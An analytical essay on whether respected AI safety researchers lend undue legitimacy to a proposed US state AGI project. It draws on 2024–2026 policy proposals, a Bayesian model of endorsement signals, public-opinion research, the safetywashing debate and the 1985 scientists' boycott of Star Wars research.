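# Whether safety researchers who join a state AGI project lend it legitimacy

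## The proposed state AGI project and the argument against joining it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The best-known companies trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private American firms. A state AGI project would be a government programme to build AGI, either in the government's own laboratories or by directing companies through contracts. As of December 2026 the United States government has announced no such project, but a commission that advises Congress has asked for one, and writers who disagree about most other things expect or demand one.

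Anyone planning a state AGI project would want to hire safety researchers, who work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities or finding ways to make them do what their developers intend. The project would need their skill and benefit from their reputations. One argument, called the legitimation argument here, holds that a respected safety researcher should refuse the job because joining would make the project look responsible and weaken the people trying to stop or restrict it from outside.

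### Proposals for a government project

The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, AI systems make a few more large jumps in ability, and leading scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close. A frightening demonstration, or the discovery that Chinese spies have penetrated the leading companies, then pushes Washington to act. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the companies "voluntarily" (Aschenbrenner's quotation marks) merge their efforts, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

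Aschenbrenner expected the project to look more like the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps as a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the large cloud providers. He thought outright nationalisation was possible but less likely.

Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, in that the project would come whether or not anyone liked it. But *Situational Awareness* also defends the project as the least bad option. He argued that a start-up cannot protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what may be a decisive weapon. He also argued that commercial competition could push companies to neglect safety, though he was not confident that a government would handle the problem competently. He told colleagues who might be asked to join that it would be "our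 duty to serve the free world", whereas under the legitimation argument some of them should decline.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The date matters less to a researcher weighing a job offer than how the project would be set up, and a second proposal was more specific about that. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, made an AGI programme the first of 32 recommendations in a report that all 12 commissioners voted to approve. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. Congress would give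 the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and funding for them. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which requires suppliers to put those orders first.

The commission's definition of AGI is stricter than most, requiring systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". Its recommendation specifies pace, scale and priority but makes no provision for safety research. This omission matters to the legitimation argument because a programme along those lines would clearly need both to employ cautious people and to be seen to employ them.

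On the day of publication, a freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, about AI and geopolitics, accused the commission of calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) instead called for a large national programme modelled on the Apollo moon programme, because Apollo was public and civilian-led. It warned that secret, militarised and centralised development would feed public suspicion of AI, and argued that nuclear power had lost public trust through its association with weapons, despite few American deaths. The wartime comparison nevertheless persisted. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2", which *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites as one sign of how far nuclear analogies have spread in AI policy.

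### Where things stand in December 2026

The Genesis Mission is one of two federal efforts that could be mistaken for a state AGI project because of their names or budgets. The Energy Department leads the programme, which funds the use of AI in scientific research. Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July 2026 and had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The programme aims to speed up science with AI tools, so a safety researcher who took Genesis money would not be joining an attempt to build AGI.

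The Super Intelligence Force sounds much closer to a state AGI project. It came out of the events of September 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, recount that a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic with a warning of existential risk, and that the resignation went viral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. President Trump had dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier in the month, but he then floated an "AI Force", by analogy with the Space Force, a branch of the military. Graham (2026), in *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'*, reported the remark on 21 September. Eight days later, Trump signed a safety accord with AI executives. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*,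 describes the administration as preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them.

The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced on 4 October is a coordinating body, not a new military branch. It has no statutory authority, budget or place in government, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Four officials lead it while holding other posts, and its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its name is weaker evidence of a state AGI project than it seems, because an executive order of 29 September had told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its stated aim, quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), is to "ensure that America continues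 to lead the World" in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Force, promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The assessment could recommend a state AGI project, but the Force in its present form is not one.

Part of the sequence Aschenbrenner predicted has happened, with alarm among the people building the technology and attention from the White House. The government has so far responded with a voluntary accord and a coordinating body.

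The commission's latest report does not seem to press for an AGI programme either. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary of the report of 18 November, describes AI proposals on security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and limits on chip exports. It mentions no AGI programme. Democrats will soon take control of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the November elections, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. A new majority that wants more control over those companies could either block a state project or demand one.

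Demands for public ownership also come from outside the national-security world. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argued in October that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. When readers took this as a call for a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted the American left to aim for expropriation. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, says he believes in the private sector but changed his mind about this one technology. Opposition is just as mixed. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer describes calls for state control or ownership as recurring with every major technological revolution, and rejects them.

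### Acceptance and desert

The word "legitimate" has two senses. In the first, a project is legitimate if its audiences accept it as proper and trustworthy, which a pollster could in principle measure. In the second, a project is legitimate if it deserves that acceptance, for example because a lawful authority set it up and its safeguards work. A project can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, since the public may distrust a careful project or admire a reckless one.

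Legitimation is the process by which someone's participation in a project raises acceptance of it. The legitimation argument is that a safety researcher's participation may raise acceptance further than the project deserves. Suppose a project with weak safeguards hires five well-known safety researchers and its managers then ignore them. Acceptance rises, but the safeguards don't improve. Now suppose the managers let the five halt a training run, and on one occasion they do. Acceptance rises here too, but the project has also become more deserving of it. The argument is strong against joining the first project and much weaker against joining the second. However, an outsider reading the staff list may be unable to tell the two apart, and the researcher may not know which kind of project it is until some time after joining.

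Respected names also matter more to a project that has to ask openly for money and consent. *Situational Awareness* notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress and even the vice president. Famous staff can't improve public opinion of a project that secret, although it may still need their names to recruit colleagues and reassure the few officials who know about it. The commission's version, however, would depend on votes in Congress, and Aschenbrenner suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials.

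### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the case for refusing runs as follows:

1. Observers read a respected safety researcher's decision to join as approval of the project.
2. That approval makes the project easier to fund, staff and defend.
3. Joining removes critics from the outside opposition, or quiets them.
4. The opposition would have made the outcome safer.
5. The loss exceeds the good that the researcher does inside.

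If all five hold, a researcher who cares about the outcome should turn the job down. The argument does not require the project to be evil or the researcher to be naive. It says joining can do harm in two separate ways. A famous researcher's name can win the project support even if that researcher never criticised anything, and the opposition can lose a useful critic even if nobody in Congress has heard of them. Both harms depend on the claim about opposition. Easier funding, for example, is a harm only if a project that had to fight for its money would have turned out safer or would never have started.

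There is some reason to think that observers treat experts' conduct as evidence. Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that when the people who build AI are themselves raising the alarm, the debate over whether government must act "should be over". A reader convinced by insiders' alarm might likewise be reassured when researchers known to worry about AI risk join a state project. This second inference is weaker, because Baird's point depends on how unusual it is for an industry to ask for its own regulation, whereas accepting an interesting job is not unusual.

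The claim about funding and staffing gets support from Chessen and Martell, who favour a national programme. Their Apollo-style plan includes heavy investment in safety research, partly because preventing serious accidents "will maintain public trust and enhance adoption". They mean trust that the programme has earned, but a less scrupulous manager could notice that hiring safety researchers brings some of that trust before they have prevented anything.

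A state project could restrict critics on its staff more than a company can. The researcher who left Anthropic in September could explain why publicly, and a national argument about slowing down followed, though it is harder to say whether the resignation caused it. Aschenbrenner expected the staff of a government project to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a secure facility and "reduced freedom to leave". A critic who joins on those terms gives up much of the ability to object in public, and perhaps the ability to quit and explain why.

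The premise about opposition is the easiest to take for granted, but opponents of a state project want different things. The Obsolete Newsletter attacked the commission's plan as the start of a race, whereas Thierer objects to government control as such. If his argument won, AGI would be left to the companies, and whether that would be safer than a government project is contested. Opposition may also change a project without stopping it, for example by making Congress attach conditions to the money. A researcher who leaves the critics' side while Congress is deciding on those conditions could weaken the critics more than one who leaves after the vote.

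The last premise is a comparison, which researchers have to make by estimating what their own decision would change, given who else has already joined or refused. The main reply to the legitimation argument, that refusal leaves the work to less cautious staff, addresses this premise. The answer can also change over time. Before Congress has funded the project, a famous safety researcher's endorsement may help decide whether it exists. Once the project is running and its staff are about to train a dangerous system, the same endorsement changes little, but competent safety work may change a great deal. People who disagree about joining can therefore agree that the argument is valid and still differ over which premises hold for a given researcher at a given stage of the project.

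## How a researcher's decision to join lends a project credibility

The legitimation argument starts from the premise that observers see a respected researcher's decision to join as approval of the project. A senator or newspaper reader cannot test whether a state AGI project is safe, but they may learn that someone who has spent a career worrying about AI has taken a job there. They assume that this person knows more about the project than they do and would have been less likely to join if it were dangerous, so they think better of the project.

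Both assumptions can be wrong. The government would probably keep much of the relevant information secret until the researcher had signed, so the researcher may have decided based on little more than newspaper reports. People also take jobs for many reasons besides thinking well of the employer.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far the news should move someone. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose an observer gives the project a 0.5 chance of being safe, and believes the researcher would join a safe project with probability 0.8 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. If the researcher joins, the observer's new estimate that the project is safe is

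(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

If the researcher refuses, the same calculation with the probabilities of refusing (0.2 and 0.8) gives 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.20.

A harm-reducer would join an unsafe project with probability 0.6 because a careful person could do some good there. The estimate then rises only to 0.57 (0.40 / 0.70) if the researcher joins, and falls to 0.33 (0.10 / 0.30) if the researcher refuses. The last row of the table adds a researcher who wants the salary and would join either kind of project with probability 0.8.

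| Chance of joining a safe project | Chance of joining an unsafe project | Estimate after joining | Estimate after refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weight of a researcher's decision to join depends on the ratio between their chance of joining a safe project and their chance of joining an unsafe one. If they are four times as likely to join a safe project, their joining multiplies the odds of safety by four. For the harm-reducer, the chances are 0.8 and 0.6, so the odds rise by only a third. The harm-reducer's refusal moves the estimate by 17 points, while acceptance moves it by 7, because someone willing to work on unsafe projects must have had a strong reason to refuse this one.

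Known harm-reducers therefore lend a project little credibility, provided the observer knows their motive. If the observer wrongly puts the harm-reducer in the first row, joining raises the observer's estimate to 0.80 when it should be 0.57. Over many such cases, with half the projects safe, the researcher would join 70% of the time and the observer's estimate would average 0.62. An observer who had the motive right would average 0.5, matching the share of projects that were safe. They could still be wrong about a particular project, but they would not generally overrate projects because of who had joined. The worry that joining wins a project more acceptance than it deserves therefore applies mostly to observers who get something wrong.

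Observers can misjudge researchers' motives, and they can also go wrong by counting only the researchers who joined. Suppose the project approaches ten researchers of the first kind, who decide independently, and three join. An observer who sees three names on the staff list and never asks about the others would put the chance that the project is safe at about 0.98. An observer who knew that seven had refused would put it below 0.01. Real decisions are not independent, so neither figure is realistic. But the project will announce its hires and has no reason to announce the offers that researchers declined.

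A researcher can try to correct the mistake about motive, as Joe Carlsmith did when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He acknowledged the concern that such moves signal "an inaccurate degree of endorsement", and published a long essay about his disagreements with the company. He thought the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that a wiser world would not yet allow any company, including Anthropic, to try to build superintelligence. He also said he could justify working at an organisation that did more harm than good if his own work there did good. In terms of the example, he was telling observers that his chance of joining an unsafe project was well above 0.2. He did not claim that it equalled his chance of joining a safe one, since he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors'.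 This seems to me about as much as one person can do, but it can only correct the mistake for people who read the essay.

### What different audiences would do

Legislators decide whether the project gets money and on what terms. A modest change in a legislator's opinion can matter a great deal if it crosses a threshold. For example, a senator who would drop a demand for outside inspections once they put the chance of safety at 0.75 or higher would keep the demand at 0.57 and drop it at 0.80.

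The closest formal treatment of this audience is *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), which models a president who knows whether a foreign adversary will honour an arms control treaty and a legislator who doesn't. A dovish president may want to cut weapons even if the adversary will cheat, so the proposal alone does little to reassure the legislator. A defence specialist in Congress who knows as much as the president can provide that reassurance by endorsing the treaty. If the specialist is hawkish enough, the endorsement remains credible even when other legislators know that the president won it with concessions on other issues, presumably because a real hawk who thought the treaty dangerous would have demanded more than the president could give. President Obama, for example, won ratification of the New START treaty by agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear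 weapons.

Like the hawk, a safety researcher is a known sceptic, and if the model applies, a salary or a large computing budget needn't destroy the value of the researcher's approval. But the hawk would rather have no treaty than a dangerous one, whereas a researcher who wants to reduce harm might join a project because it is dangerous. The result of Kreps and colleagues therefore applies only to researchers who would refuse to join a bad project. The specialist in the model also knows the truth before endorsing the treaty, while a researcher considering a job offer may not know the truth about the project.

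Potential recruits can often ask the researcher directly why they joined, which should make recruits harder to mislead. But engineers also want to work with talented people, so a famous colleague makes the job more attractive even to those who don't take the colleague's presence as a sign that the project is safe. A researcher who joined to reduce harm, and who convinced every recruit that the project was dangerous, might still help to staff it.

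The general public may not notice when a researcher joins. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which most Americans supported the treaty but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. A new hire at an AI project would probably attract less attention than a nuclear treaty, unless the researcher was already famous or the project was already controversial.

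Foreign governments would instead ask what the project means for them. Malis (2024), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, models a leader who chooses an appointee based on the advice they will give, how voters will judge the leader, and how foreign counterparts will respond. He finds a basic tension between using appointments to advance political aims and using them to advance policy aims. A state AGI project could face a similar tension. Beijing might take the hiring of well-known safety researchers as a sign that Washington would be careful, and so feel less pressure to hurry. It might also conclude that Washington believed AGI was close, and speed up. The worked example doesn't show which reaction is more likely, because its observer cares only about safety.

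Other safety researchers, who are also deciding whether to join, are likely to know the person's motives best, so they should discount the signal most accurately. Five known harm-reducers who each decided independently would together raise the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.81, slightly more than one researcher of the first kind. But if four of them joined partly because the first one had, their decisions add much less information than four independent decisions would. An outsider counting names could easily miss this, and so could a sixth researcher considering an offer.

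### What experiments on endorsement have found

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether hearing that a respected safety researcher has joined an AI project changes people's opinion of it. The nearest evidence comes from research on war, where the public also has to judge something that insiders understand better.

In *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018) ran survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews on national samples of Americans. They told some respondents what senior military leaders thought about a proposed intervention abroad before asking for their own views. Military opposition increased public opposition more than military endorsement increased support. They describe the effects as a nudge, and found them only under certain conditions. Their follow-up analysis suggested that the cues worked mainly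 by changing how legitimate a mission seemed, and less by changing how likely it seemed to succeed.

That last finding is fairly good evidence that expert opinion can change acceptance of a government project, as the first premise requires. The size of the effect supports the premise less well, because endorsement was the weaker cue and these respondents heard an explicit opinion. Taking a job is a vaguer endorsement and would probably move people less. If endorsement is also the weaker cue for AI, a researcher who publicly refuses to join or resigns could affect a project's reputation more than one who joins.

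Participants in experiments also receive every cue, whereas politicians can keep some from the public. In *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, Elizabeth Saunders (2018) uses a survey experiment and a case study of the 2009 decision to escalate the war in Afghanistan to argue that presidents bargain with the advisers whose support or opposition would most influence the public. As a result, the damaging cues that matter in experiments may reach the public in a milder form or not at all, while leaders can amplify the helpful ones. This is the same problem as the seven missing refusals, except that a government can work to create it. The directors of a state AGI project would have a reason to make concessions to a famous researcher who was about to object. Those concessions might be real safeguards or just enough to keep the objection private.

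How much an expert can move opinion also depends on how partisan the issue is. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, found that on some international issues any message could shift opinion, even one endorsed by a generic expert or an expert from the opposition, while on others only messages with a party label mattered. AI may have been nearer the first group until recently. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used a national panel of American adults from 2023 to 2025 and found that political ideology predicted views of AI science much less well than views of climate science or of science in general. This may no longer hold after the political fights over AI in the autumn of 2026.

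AI experts may not have much credibility to lend. Respondents in the same panel viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI science was causing unintended consequences. People might view safety researchers more favourably for sharing their worry, but the study compared whole fields, so it can't show whether people distinguish safety researchers from other AI scientists.

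Where the expert works also seems to matter. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found in a survey of Americans that trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities and non-profits. One in five respondents trusted nobody. A researcher who moves from a university to a state project gives up the affiliation that may have earned that trust. People who remember the old job might extend their trust to the new employer or withdraw it from the researcher, and the survey doesn't show which. In the same survey, national regulatory agencies were among the bodies that adults most wanted to determine how AI develops, ahead of technology companies, but a regulator is not the same as a government agency that builds AGI.

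The most relevant experiment on AI developers tested how their conduct affects trust. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) described imaginary companies along five dimensions, each with three levels. Each participant rated 40 of the 243 possible descriptions, the first 13 for practice. Transparency and benevolence mattered most for trust, where benevolence meant foreseeing the technology's benefits for society and taking customers' feedback into account. Following outside standards, national or international, also helped, while data quality and technical reliability mattered less. The company's staff was not one of the five dimensions. If the results carry over to governments, a project could win more trust by explaining itself and accepting outside standards than by hiring famous people. A secret project would find it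 difficult to explain itself, so it might rely more on famous hires.

*There is not one public*, a 2026 paper on how Americans judge scientists' credibility, cites earlier research in which support for scientists' influence on policy rose when people thought the scientists were acting in the public interest. A researcher who joins a project to reduce harm is acting in the public interest. Under Bayes' rule, an observer who knows this should treat the decision to join as weaker evidence that the project is good, because a public-spirited researcher might well join a bad one. But an ordinary reader may think that if a good person has joined, the project must be good too. Researchers who explain their motive could then lend the project more credibility instead of less. This would have to be tested directly, because the Bayesian argument is better evidence of how audiences should respond than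 of how they do.

### The charge of safetywashing

Critics of AI companies have made a version of the same argument under the name "safetywashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that safety researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do more harm than good in expectation. One of his reasons is that looking serious about safety helps the companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. His other reasons concern the work itself. He thinks that nobody can make such general systems safe at the speed companies are building them, that safety techniques help companies build better products, and that competition pushes researchers into work they never agreed to do.

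In the comments, Ellen expanded this argument by separating actual safety from perceived safety. He argued that outsiders will restrict a company only if they perceive its systems as unsafe. In his view, safety researchers make the systems look safer but can do very little to make them safer, so their main effect is to discourage the restrictions that could have worked. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a commenter, summarized the claim as safety teams having a much bigger impact on perceived safety than on actual safety, and Ellen accepted the summary. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the conclusion seemed to follow but doubted the premise, partly because he was more optimistic about the research.

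Cotton-Barratt also doubted that investors or regulators could tell a safety team with top researchers from a mediocre one. If they can't, the company gets its reputational benefit from having a team at all, and one good researcher who stays away changes almost nothing. A reply to the LessWrong copy of the post similarly argued that "the safety-washing will still be done, just marginally less effectively". Ellen called Cotton-Barratt's objection fair and said he would think about it. I think it holds for most researchers, whom regulators don't know, but not for the few whom legislators and journalists already know, and the legitimation argument is mainly about those few.

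Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that safety staff can make a company look less safe, for instance by monitoring its models for dangerous abilities and reporting what they find. Ellen answered that a team devoted to monitoring is good marketing, since it implies that the product is extremely powerful. They could both be right, because a report of dangerous abilities might alarm regulators but excite investors.

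Another commenter, Derek Shiller, asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen replied that he would rather the companies left near-ceremonial safety jobs unfilled and admitted they were racing ahead recklessly, though he didn't expect them to. This is a weak point in his case, because a company that loses a respected researcher is more likely to hire someone else and keep the same public message than to admit this.

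Organisations that recommend jobs can also lend employers credibility. After Ellen complained about 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice group that listed posts at the AI companies, staff member Benjamin Hilton defended the listings, saying such jobs can be the best step for some people. A reader then asked whether a group known for wanting people to do good gives the companies a "halo effect" by recommending them. In May 2024 the group updated its advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company*. It had become more concerned about these jobs over the previous year, and its overall view was "it's complicated".

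Joe Rogero uses "safetywash" somewhat differently in *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab* (2025). He argues that most of the safety work at the companies "enables or excuses continued scaling" without addressing the hard problems, and that researchers can easily safetywash despite the best intentions. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, which he describes as a breakthrough for marketable chatbots. On this account the research itself provides the excuse, so even an obscure researcher who avoids publicity may supply one.

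Rogero's version depends heavily on his technical pessimism. One commenter objected that companies had already aligned their models to a degree few people would have imagined ten years earlier, and another answered that none of this would help against a superintelligence. If the first commenter is right, much of what Rogero calls an excuse is a genuine reason for confidence. The same discussion also gave a small example of how observers discount signals from people they distrust. The heads of leading AI companies had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which one commenter cited as evidence that they took the danger seriously. Another considered one signatory dishonest and gave that signature no weight.

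Refusing a job doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because a project may still gain some credibility by adopting a university researcher's methods. A commenter on *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* observed that much of the safety research done outside the companies resembles the research inside and shares its drawbacks, including safetywashing. The same commenter thought that people work at the leading companies mainly for money and status. Observers who believe this should put company researchers close to the last row of the table, where joining is no evidence about safety.

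### What carries over to a state

Two of the uses Ellen described, persuading politicians and recruiting, apply to a state AGI project with little change, but selling to consumers mostly does not. Ellen also stressed that a company needs investors, customers and regulators all to keep tolerating it. A state project would mainly need Congress and the president, and once it had their support, the government would be supervising itself. A famous name might then reassure the officials responsible for checking its work.

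Secrecy makes researchers' names matter more to a project's credibility. Outsiders can try a company's models and read some of its research. If they can do neither with a state project, the staff list may be one of the few things they can judge it by. Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to correct the impression that their joining gives. Carlsmith secured an agreement that let him write freely about AI in general and required the company's approval only for writing about his own work there. A researcher with a security clearance might have to publish any explanation of their decision to join before starting, along with any public conditions they had set, and could find it hard to update later.

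The likely motives differ too. Government jobs usually pay less than jobs at the leading AI companies, so an observer has less reason to suspect that a researcher joined for the money. But patriotism and fear of China are strong reasons to join a state project whether or not it is safe, and Aschenbrenner appealed to both when he invoked a duty to serve the free world. A researcher who joins out of duty belongs nearer the bottom of the table than the top, though the public may rank them higher because it tends to admire people who serve their country.

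Refusals would be the hardest thing for outsiders to see. If a researcher quietly turns down a classified job, the project's staff list looks as reassuring as it did before. Anyone who wants a refusal to count as evidence therefore has to make it public, preferably with others, as scientists did in 1985 when they pledged to turn down money for missile-defence research.

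## A test of the argument: the boycott of Star Wars research

The scientists who signed the 1985 pledge refused money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. They thought that accepting it would make the programme look respectable to Congress, which is the legitimation argument applied to missile defence. Officials and critics both spoke openly about the value of scientists' participation, so the case offers some evidence of whether a government wants scientists' names attached to a project and what happens when many scientists refuse.

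President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative on television on 23 March 1983. He hoped to build a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Critics called the programme Star Wars because the plans included lasers and particle beams in space. By 1985 the administration wanted $26 billion for five years of research and development.

SDI began with less scientific backing than earlier weapons programmes. *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989) recounts that Reagan decided on it without consulting his cabinet or asking specialists in defence technology to review the idea. Physicists had urged President Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb, and some had urged President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb. SDI depended instead on Reagan's popularity, and Lakoff and York thought that a project of its size needed a strong political coalition to survive.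 They were critics of SDI, but John Bardeen, one of the White House's own advisers, also objected to the lack of consultation. Bardeen, who had won two Nobel Prizes in physics, resigned from the White House Science Council soon after Reagan announced the plan, because nobody had asked the council about it. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) reports his complaint that "he was being used for his name".

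### What officials wanted from the universities

In autumn 1984 the Pentagon's SDI organisation opened an Office of Innovative Science and Technology to fund research at universities and small businesses. Its director, James Ionson, wanted the country's best scientists because the technical problems were very hard. His office began recruiting academics in the spring of 1985 and soon received about 3,000 inquiries.

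Ionson may have wanted the researchers' reputations too. At a meeting of university researchers that March, he reportedly said that academic participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". Paul Gray, the president of MIT, cited these claims in a statement that appeared in Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* in July 1985. Gray called this a manipulative attempt to get the university's implicit endorsement while the public was still arguing about SDI, and said MIT "will not be so used".

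Gray's account is second-hand, and Ionson later denied something close to it. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that Ionson, shortly before leaving the job, dismissed as "absolute garbage" the idea that his office existed partly to build support for SDI on campuses. That denial doesn't rule out Gray's account, because an office can exist to fund research while its director also tells an audience that their names will help in Congress. Other officials seem to have treated a contract as a sign of support. In 1985 Marvin Goldberger, the president of Caltech, complained to the head of SDI about a Pentagon announcement that made Caltech look like a major centre of SDI research. According to Bridger, the university had one electrical engineer with a six-month contract for work on computing. The evidence that officials wanted researchers' names is fairly good, although most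 of it comes from people who were refusing to lend theirs.

Students at MIT suspected the Pentagon of a second motive. In a letter to the campus newspaper, they pointed out that the employees of missile and aircraft makers had swayed many congressional votes on weapons, and argued that the Pentagon wanted university researchers to become a similar constituency for SDI. Researchers could become one even if nobody in Congress cared what physicists thought of missile defence, because they would have a reason to lobby for a programme that funded them.

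Gray did not forbid anyone at MIT to take SDI money. A few days before Gray's statement, the provost, Francis Low, had explained that academic freedom let professors choose their own projects, provided they could publish the results, and that an SDI contract implied nothing about the university's position. The students estimated that SDI already funded about a quarter of the research at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. MIT was therefore trying to accept the contracts without endorsing SDI.

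Cornell required researchers applying for SDI money to state in writing that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. The Cornell physicist David Mermin thought such precautions were useless. He told Physics Today that "no set of disclaimers can neutralize the implicit scientific endorsement" that every application would convey to Congress (*Science Board and OSTP want to dump academic pork barrel*).

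Mermin was probably right about applications taken together. A briefing document from Ionson's office described the academic, business and laboratory response to its programme as "immediate and overwhelming", which left out any reservations the applicants had attached. It is less clear that he was right about individual contracts, because the Pentagon could not have issued the announcement that annoyed Goldberger if it had respected a rule like Cornell's.

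### The pledge

David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, two junior researchers at Cornell, started the boycott in May 1985. John Kogut and Michael Weissman, physicists at the University of Illinois, started their own petition, and the two campuses became the joint base of a national campaign.

An early Cornell version of the pledge said that SDI and its "political acceptance" depended on scientists' participation at every level of research. The national text, which the American Physical Society (APS) has excerpted, emphasised reputation more. Its signers called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous" and argued that individual researchers who took part would lend their institution's name to a scientifically dubious programme and "give legitimacy to this program" just when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. They promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI money and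 urged others to do the same. Their reasoning contains the first two premises of the legitimation argument, that participation looks like approval and that approval helps a project get funded.

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. They included majorities in 59 physics research departments, as the organisers defined them. A later count that year gives 3,850 and 2,850. The figures are compatible, because the organisers were still collecting signatures in May and the later count grouped senior researchers with the faculty and junior researchers with the students. By the start of 1988, more than 7,000 American scientists and engineers had signed, and more than 12,000 worldwide.

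Support was strongest in physics. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that 53 of the 73 physicists on the Illinois faculty had signed by the end of September, but the petition had made less headway among the university's engineers. At Princeton 75% of the physics faculty signed, and NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reported that the signers hoped to give the impression that the scientific community did not support SDI. Bridger notes that many signers elsewhere ordinarily accepted other military funding. Their refusal was more informative as a result, because Congress could not attribute it to a general dislike of the Pentagon.

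Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Labs, explained that scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so a pledge to refuse SDI work might amount to a promise to resign. He and others instead wrote an open letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. The letter eventually drew about 2,100 signatures from more than 130 laboratories. Signers could keep working while depriving officials of the claim that scientists almost unanimously supported SDI.

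### Objections from other scientists

Jack Ruina, an MIT professor, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that scientists rightly influence one another through peer review, but that research suffers when colleagues also judge which causes are just. His worry is most serious for junior people. Professors carried the pledge around their own departments, and a graduate student might find it hard to refuse someone who would later write them a reference.

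Still, the pledge bound only the people who signed it. Some opponents of SDI at Cornell first wanted to ban the research from campus but backed off. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, believed they had realised that political tests for research would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. He saw no real threat to colleagues who wanted SDI contracts. The Tufts University faculty voted to keep SDI research off campus, but the administration declined to enforce the vote. SDI's opponents also came under pressure. In 1985 the director of an Army laboratory at Illinois ordered an end to collaboration with scientists who had publicly opposed SDI, though he withdrew the order after heavy criticism.

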